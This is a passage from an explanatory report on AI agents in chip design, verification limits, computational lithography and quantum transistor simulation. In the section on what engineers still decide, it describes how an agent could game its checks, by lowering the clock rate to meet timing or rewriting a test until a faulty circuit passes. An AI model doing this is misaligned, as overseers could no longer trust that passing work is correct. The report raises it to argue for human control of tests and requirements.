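Physical layout is harder for agents, largely because they get the options for commands wrong. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82% on questions about the basics of layout. But when GPT-5.5, the best model overall, wrote scripts for commercial placement and routing software, only 45.5% of its scripts for Synopsys's program and 42.2% of those for Cadence's were correct on the first attempt. In about 92% of all failures,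 the model chose the right command but gave it the wrong options or left some out. An agent that could run the software would probably do better, because it could read the error message and try again.

Li and colleagues also had agents produce complete layouts in TSMC's 28 nm process. An agent working alone failed in the first stages and needed a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers to succeed. With that library, it met the timing target and removed every rule violation on the three designs reported in detail, the largest of which had about 35,000 cells. The test did not check whether each layout still matched its netlist.

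Deng, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (July 2026). They gave four language models and three types of agent the RTL of a small processor, PicoRV32, and asked them to produce a layout with commercial tools. Extra instructions on chip design helped the agents understand individual steps but did not make them finish reliably. Many failures came from commands that work differently across software versions. Among agents that got about equally far, scores for design quality relative to running time and cost differed by a factor of up to 141.

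The models in these tests are no longer the newest. Itoh and Kadomoto, for example, were using Claude Opus 5.5 by October. Scores have probably risen since then, and wrong command options should be among the easier problems to fix.

### Why a design that passes its tests may still be wrong

Better models will not solve the problem of verification, because every check has a limited scope. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) explains what each kind of check can establish. The table gives an example of an error that each could miss.

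| Check | What a pass establishes | Possible remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The circuit behaved correctly on the inputs tried | An adder is wrong for two numbers that nobody tried |
| Formal proof for a limited number of cycles | A stated rule holds for, say, the first 20 cycles | A counter overflows in cycle 256 |
| Full formal proof | A stated rule always holds, if the assumptions are right | The circuit breaks a rule that nobody stated |
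| Comparison of the RTL and the netlist | Both describe the same function | The RTL was wrong from the start |
| Timing analysis | Signals arrive in time under the conditions analysed | The circuit delivers a wrong answer on time |
| Run on an FPGA | The circuit worked for those programs on that board | Another program exposes a fault |

Simulation can cover only a tiny sample of a circuit's behaviour. Design Conductor 2.0 also designed a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers, and ran 918,000 tests on it. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, so the tests covered roughly one pair in 20 trillion. Good tests are far more useful than this fraction suggests because they concentrate on difficult cases, such as very large numbers, but they cannot rule out an error elsewhere.

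The length of a test matters too. In the Tokyo project, one change made the processor faster in a test of 10 CoreMark iterations but almost 10% slower over 8,000. At iteration 238, the component that predicts when a memory read should wait got stuck in a setting that made certain reads wait every time. The answers were still correct, so a test of correctness alone would have missed the fault. Simulating the full run took nearly four hours. The FPGA took 24.5 minutes, including the time to place and route the design, and this speed made it practical to test long runs during development.

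A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the rules that somebody has written down. For example, a program can prove that a buffer designed to hold up to eight items never overflows, but a faulty buffer that rejects every item also satisfies this rule. Somebody also has to think of the rule that the buffer must accept an item whenever it has room.

Agents are not yet good at writing such rules. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write rules for 83 existing designs, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The checking software proved 57.8% of the rules and found counterexamples to 33.3%. The rules caught only 18.3% of the errors the researchers planted in the designs. ChipOmni also wrote complete test programs for 156 small circuits, but only 56% of the programs accepted a correct circuit at the first attempt. That experiment used GPT-4o, a much older model, so newer ones may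 do considerably better.

The most awkward case is an agent that writes both the design and the tests. Suppose the specification for the four-bit adder doesn't cover negative numbers. The bits 1111 mean 15 if all numbers are positive, but −1 in the usual code for signed numbers. Adding 0001 should give 16 in the first case and 0 in the second. An agent that assumes positive numbers will build an adder that gives 16 and write tests that expect 16. The adder will pass every test, even if the customer wanted signed numbers and the answer should be 0.

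A second agent may not help, because it may have had similar training and read the specification in the same way. Wang points out that running the same flawed check through several models adds much less confidence than independent trials would. Spike, which other people had written, protected VerCore from this kind of error. The TurboQuant project had a software version of the method to compare with. A company developing an entirely new product may have no such reference until it writes one, and that reference could contain the same misunderstanding.

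The code that agents use to measure their designs can also be wrong. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter*, Noori Zadeh, Prasad and Elamien (2026) had agents design an analog filter for heart monitors, from the choice of circuit to the layout. The specification required a phase lag (a delay measured as an angle) of at least 330°. The agents discovered that their measurement code had reported a lag of 320.7° as 368.6°, which is above the minimum. Correcting the error ruled out their strongest candidate.

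The agents deserve credit for finding this error, but they missed another problem. After they had approved the design, a human reviewer asked for a mathematical analysis of the circuit, which showed that the filter's response changed in character in 7 of 45 combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. The agents had sized the filter's components using a hand-derived model that does not capture this effect. Noori Zadeh and colleagues have so far tested the filter only in simulation.

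### What engineers still decide

The companies that sell design software now offer their own agents. Cadence has announced ChipStack to handle some of the work on RTL and its tests. Siemens has added agents to its verification software, Questa One, to help plan, run and debug tests. Synopsys reports reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster in one selected workflow. Wang warns that the companies' figures come from different tasks and use different standards for accepting a result. The figures therefore cannot be compared with each other, and they do not measure how much sooner a whole chip is ready.

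In the research projects, people still set the goals and decided whether to accept the results. In Tokyo, a person set the target for each stage, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. This took little of that person's time. For three of the changes in the final processor, the person sent 11 recorded messages, while the agents ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts. The person supervising the filter approved the specification and the layout plan, and accepted that the filter missed a phase requirement under one set of conditions.

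Wang proposes making this division of work a formal rule. An agent could change the design and read the test results, but could not change the requirements, the official tests or the standard for passing. Otherwise, it could meet a timing target by lowering the clock rate, or rewrite a test until a faulty circuit passed. When a test really is wrong, a person should approve the correction as a change to the specification.

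People have good reason to stay in charge of accepting chip designs, because a fault found after manufacture may require a new set of masks. A set for a 2 nm process costs an estimated $30 million or more, according to Krishna and colleagues.

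## How much computation does it take to print smaller features?

Calculating the masks for one advanced chip can take 30 million or more hours of processor time. Light blurs shapes that are smaller than its wavelength, so software has to find a distorted mask pattern that will print the intended shape. This work, called computational lithography, relies on classical optics and chemistry rather than quantum mechanics. Every leading-edge process needs it, but shorter wavelengths and better lenses have done more to shrink features.

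### What "2 nm" means

The number in a process name such as "2 nm" stopped matching any measurable structure on the chip around the 28 and 22 nm generations, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. Engineers instead compare pitches. A pitch is the distance from one edge of a feature to the same edge of the next, so it covers one line and one gap.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists Intel's pitches. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* reports that TSMC disclosed a gate pitch of 45 nm for its first 3 nm process, N3B. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* puts TSMC's 3 nm gate pitch 6 nm below that of the 5 nm process. The figure for the Chinese foundry SMIC comes from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* by STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who took a chip apart and measured it.

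| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Tightest wire pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 54 or 60 | 40 |
| Intel 3 | 50 | 30 |
| Intel 18A ("1.8 nm") | 50 | 32 |
| TSMC N5 ("5 nm") | 51 | – |
| TSMC N3B ("3 nm") | 45 | – |
| SMIC N+3 ("7 nm") | – | 32.5 |

Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use the 18A process, have a wire pitch of 36 nm, so SMIC's "7 nm" chip has tighter wiring than Intel's "1.8 nm" one. But the SMIC chip fits 38% fewer transistors into a given area than Intel's densest cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Wire pitch alone is therefore not a good measure of a process either.

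TechSpot reports that TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm process in the last quarter of 2025. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complains that TSMC's conference paper on the process gives no pitches. The paper does give a density at least 1.15 times that of the 3 nm process. If that gain came entirely from smaller dimensions, they would have shrunk by about 7%, compared with the one-third drop from 3 to 2 in the process name.

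### The smallest lines a lens can print

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, gives the limit as

half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the mask pattern, the illumination angle and the resist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer).

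For evenly spaced lines, *k*₁ cannot go below 0.25. A mask with such lines splits the light into several beams, and the angle between the beams grows as the lines get closer together. The lens has to catch at least two of these beams to form a striped pattern on the wafer. At *k*₁ = 0.25, the two beams barely fit through opposite edges of the lens.

The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With a *k*₁ of 0.3, the standard EUV lens and the newer "High NA" lens give:

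- NA 0.33: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12.3 nm
- NA 0.55: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 7.4 nm

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* quotes a resolution of 8 nm for the High NA machines, which corresponds to a *k*₁ of about 0.33.

Older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Even at the limit of 0.25, their half-pitch is 36 nm, which gives a pitch of 71 nm. Export bans prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it has to make its wires, which have a 32.5 nm pitch, in stages. Doubling the number of lines would only reduce the pitch to 36 nm, so SMIC uses quadruple patterning. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC now exposes some layers up to four times.

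### Optical proximity correction, step by step

If the mask were a simple copy of the intended shapes, the lens would lose their finest detail. Corners would print round and lines would come out short. A line's printed width would also depend on its neighbours, because some of their light spills over. Vivek Singh of NVIDIA told DCD that even a $300 million "camera" lacks the resolution to print a modern chip without extra tricks.

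The most common method is optical proximity correction (OPC), which changes the mask to cancel these errors in advance. The software cuts the edge of every shape into short segments. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre imec, describes the loop that follows.

1. **Simulate the image.** The program calculates how brightly the light will fall on each point of the wafer, and from that where the edges will print.
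2. **Measure the error.** For each segment, it finds the distance between the printed edge and the wanted edge.
3. **Propose moves.** It shifts each segment to reduce the error, taking account of how strongly the printed edge reacts to a change in the mask.
4. **Check the mask rules.** It rejects moves that would make a gap or a piece of the mask too narrow to manufacture.
5. **Repeat** with the new mask.

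Suppose the end of a line prints 6 nm short, and moving the edge on the mask by 1 nm moves the printed edge by 2 nm. The program then moves the mask edge out by 3 nm. In the next round, the line may print 1 nm too long because its neighbours have also moved, so the program moves the mask edge back by 0.5 nm. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used 16 rounds to produce the finished masks on which they trained a neural network.

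Step 1 takes the most time, often about half the total. Its central formula is

*I* = Σ *w*ₖ |*M* ⊗ φₖ|²

Here *I* is the brightness and *M* is the light leaving the mask. Each φₖ is a fixed blurring pattern, and ⊗ means blurring *M* with that pattern. The program squares the magnitude of each result, multiplies the square by a weight *w*ₖ and adds up the products. The blurring patterns depend only on the light source and the lens, so the program can calculate them once and use them for the whole chip. It then blurs the image a little more to imitate the resist, and draws the printed edge where the brightness crosses a threshold.

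### Inverse lithography

OPC starts with the wanted shapes and adjusts their edges. Inverse lithography (ILT) instead searches for any mask whose print matches the target. Peng (2024), in *A Tale of Three Trends*, writes the quantity to minimise as

*H*(φ) = ∬ |*F*(φ) − ψ|² d*x* d*y*

where φ is now the mask, *F*(φ) is its simulated print and ψ is the target. The integral adds up the squared mismatch over the whole area.

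One common method represents the mask as a surface. Its height at each point is the distance to the nearest edge of a mask shape, positive inside the shape and negative outside, so the edges are where the height is zero. The program simulates the print, calculates how a small change in height at each point would affect *H*, adjusts the heights to reduce *H*, and repeats. The shapes can bend freely, and a new one appears wherever the surface rises above zero outside the existing shapes. Some of these new shapes are assist features, which are too small to print but improve the image of the shapes next to them.

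This freedom makes ILT slow. In *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025), the search may take up to 200 steps. Peng, who works at Siemens, says traditional ILT takes about 20 times as long to run as OPC. In one of his examples, a curved ILT mask printed correctly over a focus range of 110 nm, compared with 49 nm for a standard OPC mask. With a wider range, small bumps in the wafer do less harm.

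ILT became a commercial product in the early 2000s, but according to Peng, it has been used in high-volume manufacturing only since about 2021. Memory makers adopted it first because they could perfect one small pattern and repeat it across the chip. For processors, curved masks also took about ten times as long to write as masks with straight edges. Newer machines have removed that obstacle by writing with many electron beams at once, which takes the same time whatever the shapes.

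### Photons, molecules and random errors

The calculations described so far treat light as a classical wave. When the mask's thickness matters, the program solves the classical equations of electromagnetism to find how the mask's edges scatter light. Modelling the resist also requires chemistry. In a common type of resist, exposure releases acid, which spreads while the wafer bakes and makes the exposed resist easier or harder to dissolve. Peng models this with equations for the average concentrations of the acid and of a base that neutralises it. These models don't describe the electrons in the finished transistor, whose behaviour may require quantum mechanics.

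Averages become less reliable as features shrink, because light arrives in separate photons and acid consists of separate molecules. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same amount of energy contains about a fourteenth as many photons.

Suppose an exposure delivers 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 20 EUV photons per square nanometre. At the edge of a line, where the light is perhaps half as bright, a 5 nm by 5 nm patch would receive about 250 photons. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, 50 remain. Random counts typically vary by about their square root, so this count would vary by about 7 photons, or 14%. With 193 nm light, the variation would be about 4%.

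Such variation makes edges rough, and sometimes it closes a hole or joins two wires. A chip with ten billion contact holes would have about ten faulty ones even if only one in a billion failed. OPC cannot predict where these errors will occur, but it can make the image sharper, so the same variation moves an edge less. Using more light for each exposure also helps, but it takes longer.

Engineers estimate the risk by repeating the simulation with different random numbers. *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI*, a Synopsys talk (Buehler-Garcia, 2026), shows an example in which 400 trials gave a range of line widths, electrical resistances and short circuits.

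### How fast the work is growing

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues corrected 25 test layouts with 1.6 billion polygons in 22 mm², or about 73 million per square millimetre. At that density, one layer of the largest chip that fits into a single exposure, 858 mm², would have about 62 billion polygons. Storing just four corners for each, at eight bytes per corner, would take 2 terabytes, and correction adds many more corners. File formats save space by storing a repeated pattern only once, but this works less well after correction because identical shapes with different neighbours need different changes. Curves made of many short straight pieces enlarge the files further, but a newer format makes the files smaller by describing each curve with a few control points.

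NVIDIA's H100 processor needs 89 masks. Electronic Design reports that, according to NVIDIA, each could take up to half a month to calculate on ordinary processors (CPUs). ICTbusiness' *AMD Achieves First TSMC N2 Product Silicon Milestone* gives a figure of 30 million or more CPU hours for a typical set of masks, and tens of billions of CPU hours a year for the total at leading foundries. Ten billion CPU hours is equivalent to more than a million CPUs running around the clock for a year.

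Buehler-Garcia charts the running time per square millimetre for processes from 28 nm to "2 nm and beyond", on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000. If the chart uses most of its scale, the computation needed for the same area has grown more than ten-thousandfold. Extra transistors explain only a small part of that growth. For instance, TSMC's step from 3 nm to 2 nm increased density by as little as 15%.

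The calculation has become much harder. Early models needed little more than a brightness threshold. Later ones added the thickness of the mask, the three-dimensional shape of the resist, stray light in EUV machines and random variation. The models for each new process include the earlier effects and add new ones. The software also has to allow for high NA lenses shrinking the pattern by different amounts in the two directions.

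### What cuLitho speeds up

In 2023, NVIDIA introduced cuLitho, a library that other companies can build into their lithography software to move this work from CPUs to graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are well suited to calculating images because they can work on many points at once. But if imaging takes half the running time, speeding up imaging alone can at most double the overall speed. A 34-fold gain requires speeding up at least 97% of the work, including the less regular tasks of combining polygons and checking the distances between their edges.

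Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured these average speeds on their 25 layouts:

| Calculation on the GPU | Speed relative to the CPU |
|---|---|
| Same correction as the CPU, at one focus setting | 34 times |
| The same, with a machine-learned first guess | 57 times |
| Correction for three focus settings | 14 times |
| The same, with a machine-learned first guess | 24 times |

The CPU corrected for only one focus setting throughout, so the last two rows understate the gain in speed for equal work.

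They then made masks with both methods and printed wafers at imec. Correcting for three focus settings increased the focus range over which the pattern printed acceptably from 59 nm to 80 nm, and cut the average error in line width from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. At best focus, the two sets of masks performed about equally. A CPU running the same three-focus calculation should have produced much the same mask, but more slowly. The wafers are therefore good evidence that extra computation improves printing, and the GPU matters because it makes that computation fast enough to be practical.

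TSMC is the most important user of cuLitho. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that tests with TSMC had shown a 45-fold speedup for curved masks and a nearly 60-fold speedup for masks with straight edges, and that TSMC was moving cuLitho into production. In June, NVIDIA (2026) reported a much smaller gain from TSMC's use of cuLitho, a 20–50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time over CPUs at the same cost of ownership.

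The two results are compatible if GPU systems are much more expensive. A system that works 45 times as fast but costs 30 times as much to own does 50% more work for the same money. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate a larger saving, with GPUs cutting the computing cost per layer by a factor of 5.7. Their estimate is for a hypothetical data centre that processes 30 full-size layers a day, where 353 GPU systems would replace 40,690 CPU servers and reduce power use from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts. The TSMC figure is a better guide to what a foundry gains, because it comes from a company that uses the software.

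Other suppliers report different speedups. Synopsys, whose OPC program was used in the imec tests, claims a 20-fold gain. One GPU system matches 20 CPU systems and uses half their power, according to Buehler-Garcia's figures. That energy saving is far smaller than NVIDIA's. Siemens and NVIDIA announced in October 2026 that they had built cuLitho into Siemens's Calibre software, with a speedup of up to 12 times (이, 2026, *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*). These programs do different calculations on different hardware, so they can't be ranked by these figures.

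### What machine learning replaces

In the imec tests, a neural network replaced the early rounds of the correction loop. It received three pictures of each piece of the layout: the wanted shapes, their simulated image, and a map of how the image would respond to changes in the mask. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained it to predict the mask that ordinary OPC reaches after 16 rounds. They converted its prediction into movements of the original edge segments, and the normal loop continued from there. The loop needed half as many rounds, which made the whole process 1.7 times as fast.

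The result is still checked by simulation and against the mask rules, so a poor guess adds time but should not produce a bad mask. In a test with 192 million polygons, the masks satisfied all seven mask rules that the team checked, and their simulated edges were as accurate as those from the GPU method without machine learning.

Siemens uses machine learning for ILT in a similar way. It says its program predicts the main shapes and the assist features, which the software then optimises further. Peng reports that an early version ran about 55 times as fast as full ILT. On 2 nm layouts, it scored just over 80% on a measure that counts both missing and unwanted assist features, so its predictions still need substantial correction in the later steps.

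Machine learning can also replace part of the simulation. Peng describes neural networks, trained on electron-microscope pictures of real wafers, that predict how the resist and the etching will change a shape. Errors in the simulation are more dangerous because the loop will settle on a mask that looks perfect in the computer but prints badly. Engineers have to catch such errors by comparing the predictions with measurements of wafers that were not used in training.

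### Software or better machines?

Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues report in *The High NA EUV exposure tool* that the resolution of printing machines has improved about a hundredfold in 35 years. Over that time the wavelength of the light fell from 436 to 13.5 nm, a factor of 32, so larger apertures and lower *k*₁ together account for a factor of only about three. Computation accounts for part of the reduction in *k*₁, and better resists and illumination account for the rest. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an illuminator with 4,000 adjustable mirrors that shape the light before it reaches the mask.

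Computation matters more between changes of wavelength, when several generations of chips use the same light. Buehler-Garcia argues that each advance in correction has made another generation possible at a fraction of the cost of new machines. Synopsys, which sells the correction software, has an interest in this argument, but the formula gives it some support. With a *k*₁ of 0.5, the starting point of his chart of correction methods, a standard EUV machine would print a pitch of 41 nm. Intel 18A's wires have a pitch of 32 nm, which corresponds to a *k*₁ of 0.39, and imec's tightest test wires have a pitch of 28 nm, which corresponds to 0.34. Software, illumination and resists together have therefore reduced the pitch by 22–32%. By comparison, the change from 193 nm machines to EUV reduced λ/NA by 71%.

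Better machines can make some of the computation unnecessary for a while. Peng writes that ILT was not essential for processors when it first appeared, because putting water under the lens had improved the resolution enough.

SMIC has shown that a foundry can also get smaller features without EUV by repeating manufacturing steps, but this is expensive. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists larger chips, lower yields and longer manufacturing times among the drawbacks. TSMC's first 3 nm process exposed some layers to EUV more than once. James reports that the cheaper N3E version went back to single exposures on some of those layers, which reduced density somewhat.

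High NA machines are the next large step in optics, and would reduce λ/NA by another 40%. Samsung and TSMC have committed to using them, according to *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (Leong, 2026). Each exposure covers only half the usual area, so a large processor needs two precisely aligned exposures. Chipmakers want masks twice as long to avoid this, but the change may take years, according to *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* (Shilov, 2026).

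Some recent gains in density did not require finer printing. Intel 18A has the same gate pitch as Intel 3 and a slightly wider wire pitch, yet Intel (2026) reports 1.3 times the chip density. Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the chip and made its densest cells 160 nm tall instead of 210 nm, a ratio of 1.3. The wider wire pitch let Intel print wires in a single EUV exposure, which cut the number of masks for two of the lowest wiring layers by up to 44%.

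## When does a transistor have to be simulated with quantum mechanics?

Quantum mechanics is hard to leave out of a simulation when the insulator beside a transistor's gate is thinner than about 2 nm, its channel is thinner than about 4 nm, or its gate is shorter than about 10 nm. Leading-edge transistors are at or near these limits. Engineers still mostly design them with classical models adjusted to match measurements, because a full quantum calculation for one device can take hours on a supercomputer.

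Electrons enter a transistor at the source, cross a silicon channel and leave at the drain. A thin insulator separates the channel from an electrode called the gate. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel blocks most electrons from the source. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, and current flows. In the newest designs, the channel is a stack of thin silicon ribbons, and the gate surrounds each one. Device simulation, also called TCAD, predicts the current at each voltage, so engineers can compare shapes and materials before making a wafer.

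### Drift-diffusion: electrons as a fluid

Drift-diffusion is the simplest of the common models. It treats electrons as a charged fluid. In one dimension, the current is

*J* = *q n μ F* + *q D* d*n*/d*x*

Here *J* is the current per unit area, *q* is the size of an electron's charge and *n* is the number of electrons per unit volume. The first term is drift, the movement of electrons caused by the electric field *F*. The mobility *μ* measures how easily electrons move through the material. The second term is diffusion, the spread of electrons from crowded regions to emptier ones, and *D* sets how fast they spread.

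The program divides the transistor into small cells and starts with an estimated voltage in each. It calculates where the electrons would go, then uses Poisson's equation, which the quantum models also need, to calculate the voltages those electrons would produce. It repeats these steps until the voltages and electron positions are consistent.

Mobility is an average over many collisions. Electrons in silicon travel roughly 10 nm between collisions, so many would cross a 12 nm channel with one collision or none, and the average would describe them badly. Engineers can correct this without quantum mechanics by following individual electrons as classical particles. A more basic problem is that a classical electron can never get past a barrier higher than its own energy, so drift-diffusion predicts no leakage through a perfect insulator, however thin.

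### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

In quantum mechanics, an electron behaves as a wave. The wave does not stop at a barrier but fades inside it, so if the barrier is thin, a little of the wave comes out on the other side. This is tunnelling. For a simple rectangular barrier of thickness *d*, the fraction of electrons that get through is roughly

*T* ≈ exp(−2*κd*), with *κ* = √(2*mφ*) / *ħ*

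Here *φ* is the height of the barrier above the electron's energy, and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The effective mass *m* accounts for how the surrounding atoms change the electron's response to a force.

For silicon oxide, the barrier is about 3.1 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. With an effective mass of 0.4 times that of a free electron, *κ* is about 5.7 per nanometre. The two thicknesses below then give:

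- 2.0 nm: exp(−22.8) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰
- 1.2 nm: exp(−13.7) ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶

Thinning the oxide by 0.8 nm, the width of a few atoms, increases the leakage about 9,000-fold, or roughly tenfold for each 0.2 nm. The formula is only approximate because the gate voltage tilts the barrier, but it shows why chipmakers could not keep thinning silicon oxide. They switched to hafnium-based insulators, which give the gate the same control over the channel with a thicker layer.

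The problem returns with each new channel material. *Efficient Simulation of Gate Leakage Currents in Ultra-scaled Transistors from First Principles* (2026) examines a channel made of a single layer of tungsten disulfide, which has no oxide of its own, with 1.8 nm of boron nitride as the insulator. Conventional quantum simulation programs let electrons enter only at the source and drain, so the researchers had to add the gate as a third entry point.

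### Thin channels, short gates and single atoms

A thin channel also changes the energy of the electrons inside it. Only certain wavelengths fit into the layer, as on a guitar string, and a thinner layer forces the electrons into shorter waves with more energy. If the electrons cannot leave a layer of thickness *t*, their lowest energy is

*E*₁ = π²*ħ*² / (2*mt*²)

With an effective mass of 0.92, a typical value for electrons in silicon, the confinement energy is 0.016 eV in a 5 nm layer and 0.18 eV in a 1.5 nm layer. The typical thermal energy at room temperature is 0.026 eV, so confinement has a small effect at 5 nm and a large one at 1.5 nm. The two energies are equal at about 4 nm. A transistor with the 1.5 nm layer may need up to 0.18 volts more to turn on, a lot for a chip that runs on about 0.7 volts. If that layer were one atomic layer thinner, the confinement energy would rise by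 another 0.04 eV.

Electrons can also tunnel from the source to the drain while the transistor is off. Suppose the barrier between them is 0.4 eV high and the effective mass is 0.19 times the free electron mass. The probability of tunnelling is then about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for a 10 nm barrier and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for a 5 nm one. Roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the electrons have enough thermal energy to go over the barrier. In this example, nearly all the leakage at 10 nm therefore goes over the barrier, while most of it at 5 nm tunnels through. Real barriers are rounded and thinner near the top, so tunnelling starts to matter at somewhat longer gates. *Ab-initio Quantum Transport with the GW Approximation* (Vetsch, Maeder and colleagues, 2025) cites experimental Intel transistors with 6 nm gates.

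Single atoms can also affect how a transistor behaves. Engineers add dopants, foreign atoms such as phosphorus or boron, to control how many electrons a region has. A channel 5 nm thick, 25 nm wide and 12 nm long with 10¹⁸ dopants per cubic centimetre would contain 1.5 of them on average. By chance, about 22% of such channels would have none and about 7% would have four or more, so transistors of the same design would switch at different voltages. Partly for this reason, modern channels have few dopants, but the source and drain need many, and some stray into the channel. This variation comes from chance rather than quantum mechanics, and a classical program can include it by placing the dopants one by one. Calculating how an electron wave passes a dopant in a narrow ribbon does require quantum mechanics.

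### Corrections to the classical model

Quantum-corrected drift-diffusion is the least computationally demanding way to include some of these effects. An electron wave almost vanishes at the insulator, so the electrons are densest about a nanometre inside the silicon, whereas classical models put the most electrons right against it. The correction adds a force that pushes electrons away from the surface and depends on how sharply their density changes. A nanometre of silicon weakens the gate's control about as much as a third of a nanometre of silicon oxide, which is like making a 1.2 nm oxide layer 28% thicker. Separate formulas can account for tunnelling.

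These corrections contain numbers that engineers fit to measurements or to better simulations. Mathieu Luisier of ETH Zurich, who develops quantum device simulators, calls them "knobs" in OLCF's *Frontier supercomputer simulates next generation transistors at exascale* (2025). He says that with enough of them, engineers can reproduce almost any measurement from a factory, but cannot fully trust the predictions once they change the transistor's shape or material. Luisier has a competing method to promote, but fitted models generally have this problem. A corrected classical model is therefore sensible for adjusting a transistor that a factory already makes, but much less reliable for choosing between transistors that nobody has built.

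### Schrödinger–Poisson: the allowed waves

A Schrödinger–Poisson program calculates the electron waves instead of approximating their effects. It solves Schrödinger's equation across the channel to find which waves fit and the energy of each. It then calculates how many electrons occupy each one, uses Poisson's equation to find the voltages those electrons produce, and repeats with the new voltages until they stop changing.

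This gives the confinement energy and the position of the electrons without a fitted correction. But the basic method treats the channel as a closed box, while electrons constantly enter a working transistor at one end and leave at the other. Engineers can add a separate formula for the current, which works well if the waves change little along the channel. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), models with closed or repeating boundaries failed to reproduce important conductive properties of some advanced devices and wires, but modelling these as open systems gave useful predictions. The paper lists tunnel junctions and transistors whose gate surrounds the channel as devices that need open-system models.

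### Non-equilibrium Green's functions: waves that carry current

The method of non-equilibrium Green's functions (NEGF) describes an open device with a current flowing through it. A Green's function gives the response at one point to an electron that enters at another. Ziogas, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Extreme-Scale Ab initio Dissipative Quantum Transport Simulations*, write the central equation as follows, apart from a term for momentum:

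(*E* **S** − **H** − **Σ**(*E*)) **G**(*E*) = **I**

The symbols in bold are large tables of numbers (matrices):

- *E* is the energy of the electron.
- **H**, the Hamiltonian, contains the energy of an electron in each atomic orbital and the strength of the connections between orbitals. An orbital is one of the shapes an electron's wave can take around an atom.
- **S** records how much the orbitals overlap.
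- **Σ**, the self-energy, adds the effects of the source and drain, and of any collisions.
- **G** is the Green's function, the unknown.
- **I** is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1.

A device with only one energy level, *ε*, turns all of these into ordinary numbers. If the source and drain are equally well connected to the level, and *γ* measures the strength of each connection, the fraction of electrons that get through is

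*T*(*E*) = *γ*² / ((*E* − *ε*)² + *γ*²)

An electron with exactly the energy of the level always gets through. If its energy differs by 3*γ*, it has a one in ten chance. The program finds the current by adding up *T* over all energies, weighting each by the difference between how full the source and the drain are at that energy.

For a real transistor with 10,240 atoms and 12 orbitals per atom, the matrices have about 123,000 rows, and the program has to solve the equation for at least 1,000 energies. It saves work by cutting the device into slices that interact only with their neighbours, then working through them from one end to the other and back.

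Collisions make the method need so much computation. Without them, the program can solve the equation for each energy separately. When an electron collides with a vibrating atom, it gains or loses energy, which links the calculations for different energies. **Σ** then depends on **G**, so the program has to recalculate each in turn until both stop changing. According to *Acceleration of Atomistic NEGF* (Luisier, Vetsch and colleagues, 2026), most simulations starting from the atoms alone still leave collisions out.

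### Density functional theory: from atoms to materials

The Hamiltonian for NEGF can come from a tight-binding model, which uses a few orbitals per atom and connection strengths usually fitted to a known material. Programs that use such models can simulate around 100,000 atoms when they leave out collisions. But Ziogas and colleagues consider these programs too inaccurate for metal contacts, disordered layers and the boundaries between materials, which are all common in transistors.

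Density functional theory (DFT) can calculate the Hamiltonian from the types and positions of the atoms, without measurements of the material. Solving Schrödinger's equation directly for many electrons is hopeless because the wave depends on the position of every electron. A single silicon atom has 14 electrons and therefore 42 coordinates. With just ten grid points for each coordinate, the program would have to store 10⁴² numbers. DFT works with the electron density *n*, which has only three coordinates and needs 1,000 numbers on the same grid. The equation is

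[−(*ħ*²/2*m*)∇² + *V*(nuclei) + *V*(electrons) + *V*(xc)] *ψ*ᵢ = *ε*ᵢ *ψ*ᵢ

Each *ψ*ᵢ is the wave of one electron and *ε*ᵢ is its energy. The term with ∇² gives the energy of motion, where *m* is the ordinary electron mass. *V*(nuclei) is the attraction of the atomic nuclei, *V*(electrons) is the average repulsion from all the electrons, and the exchange-correlation term, *V*(xc), covers all other effects electrons have on one another. The program starts with a guessed density, calculates the last two terms from it, solves for the waves, adds up their squares to get a new density and repeats.

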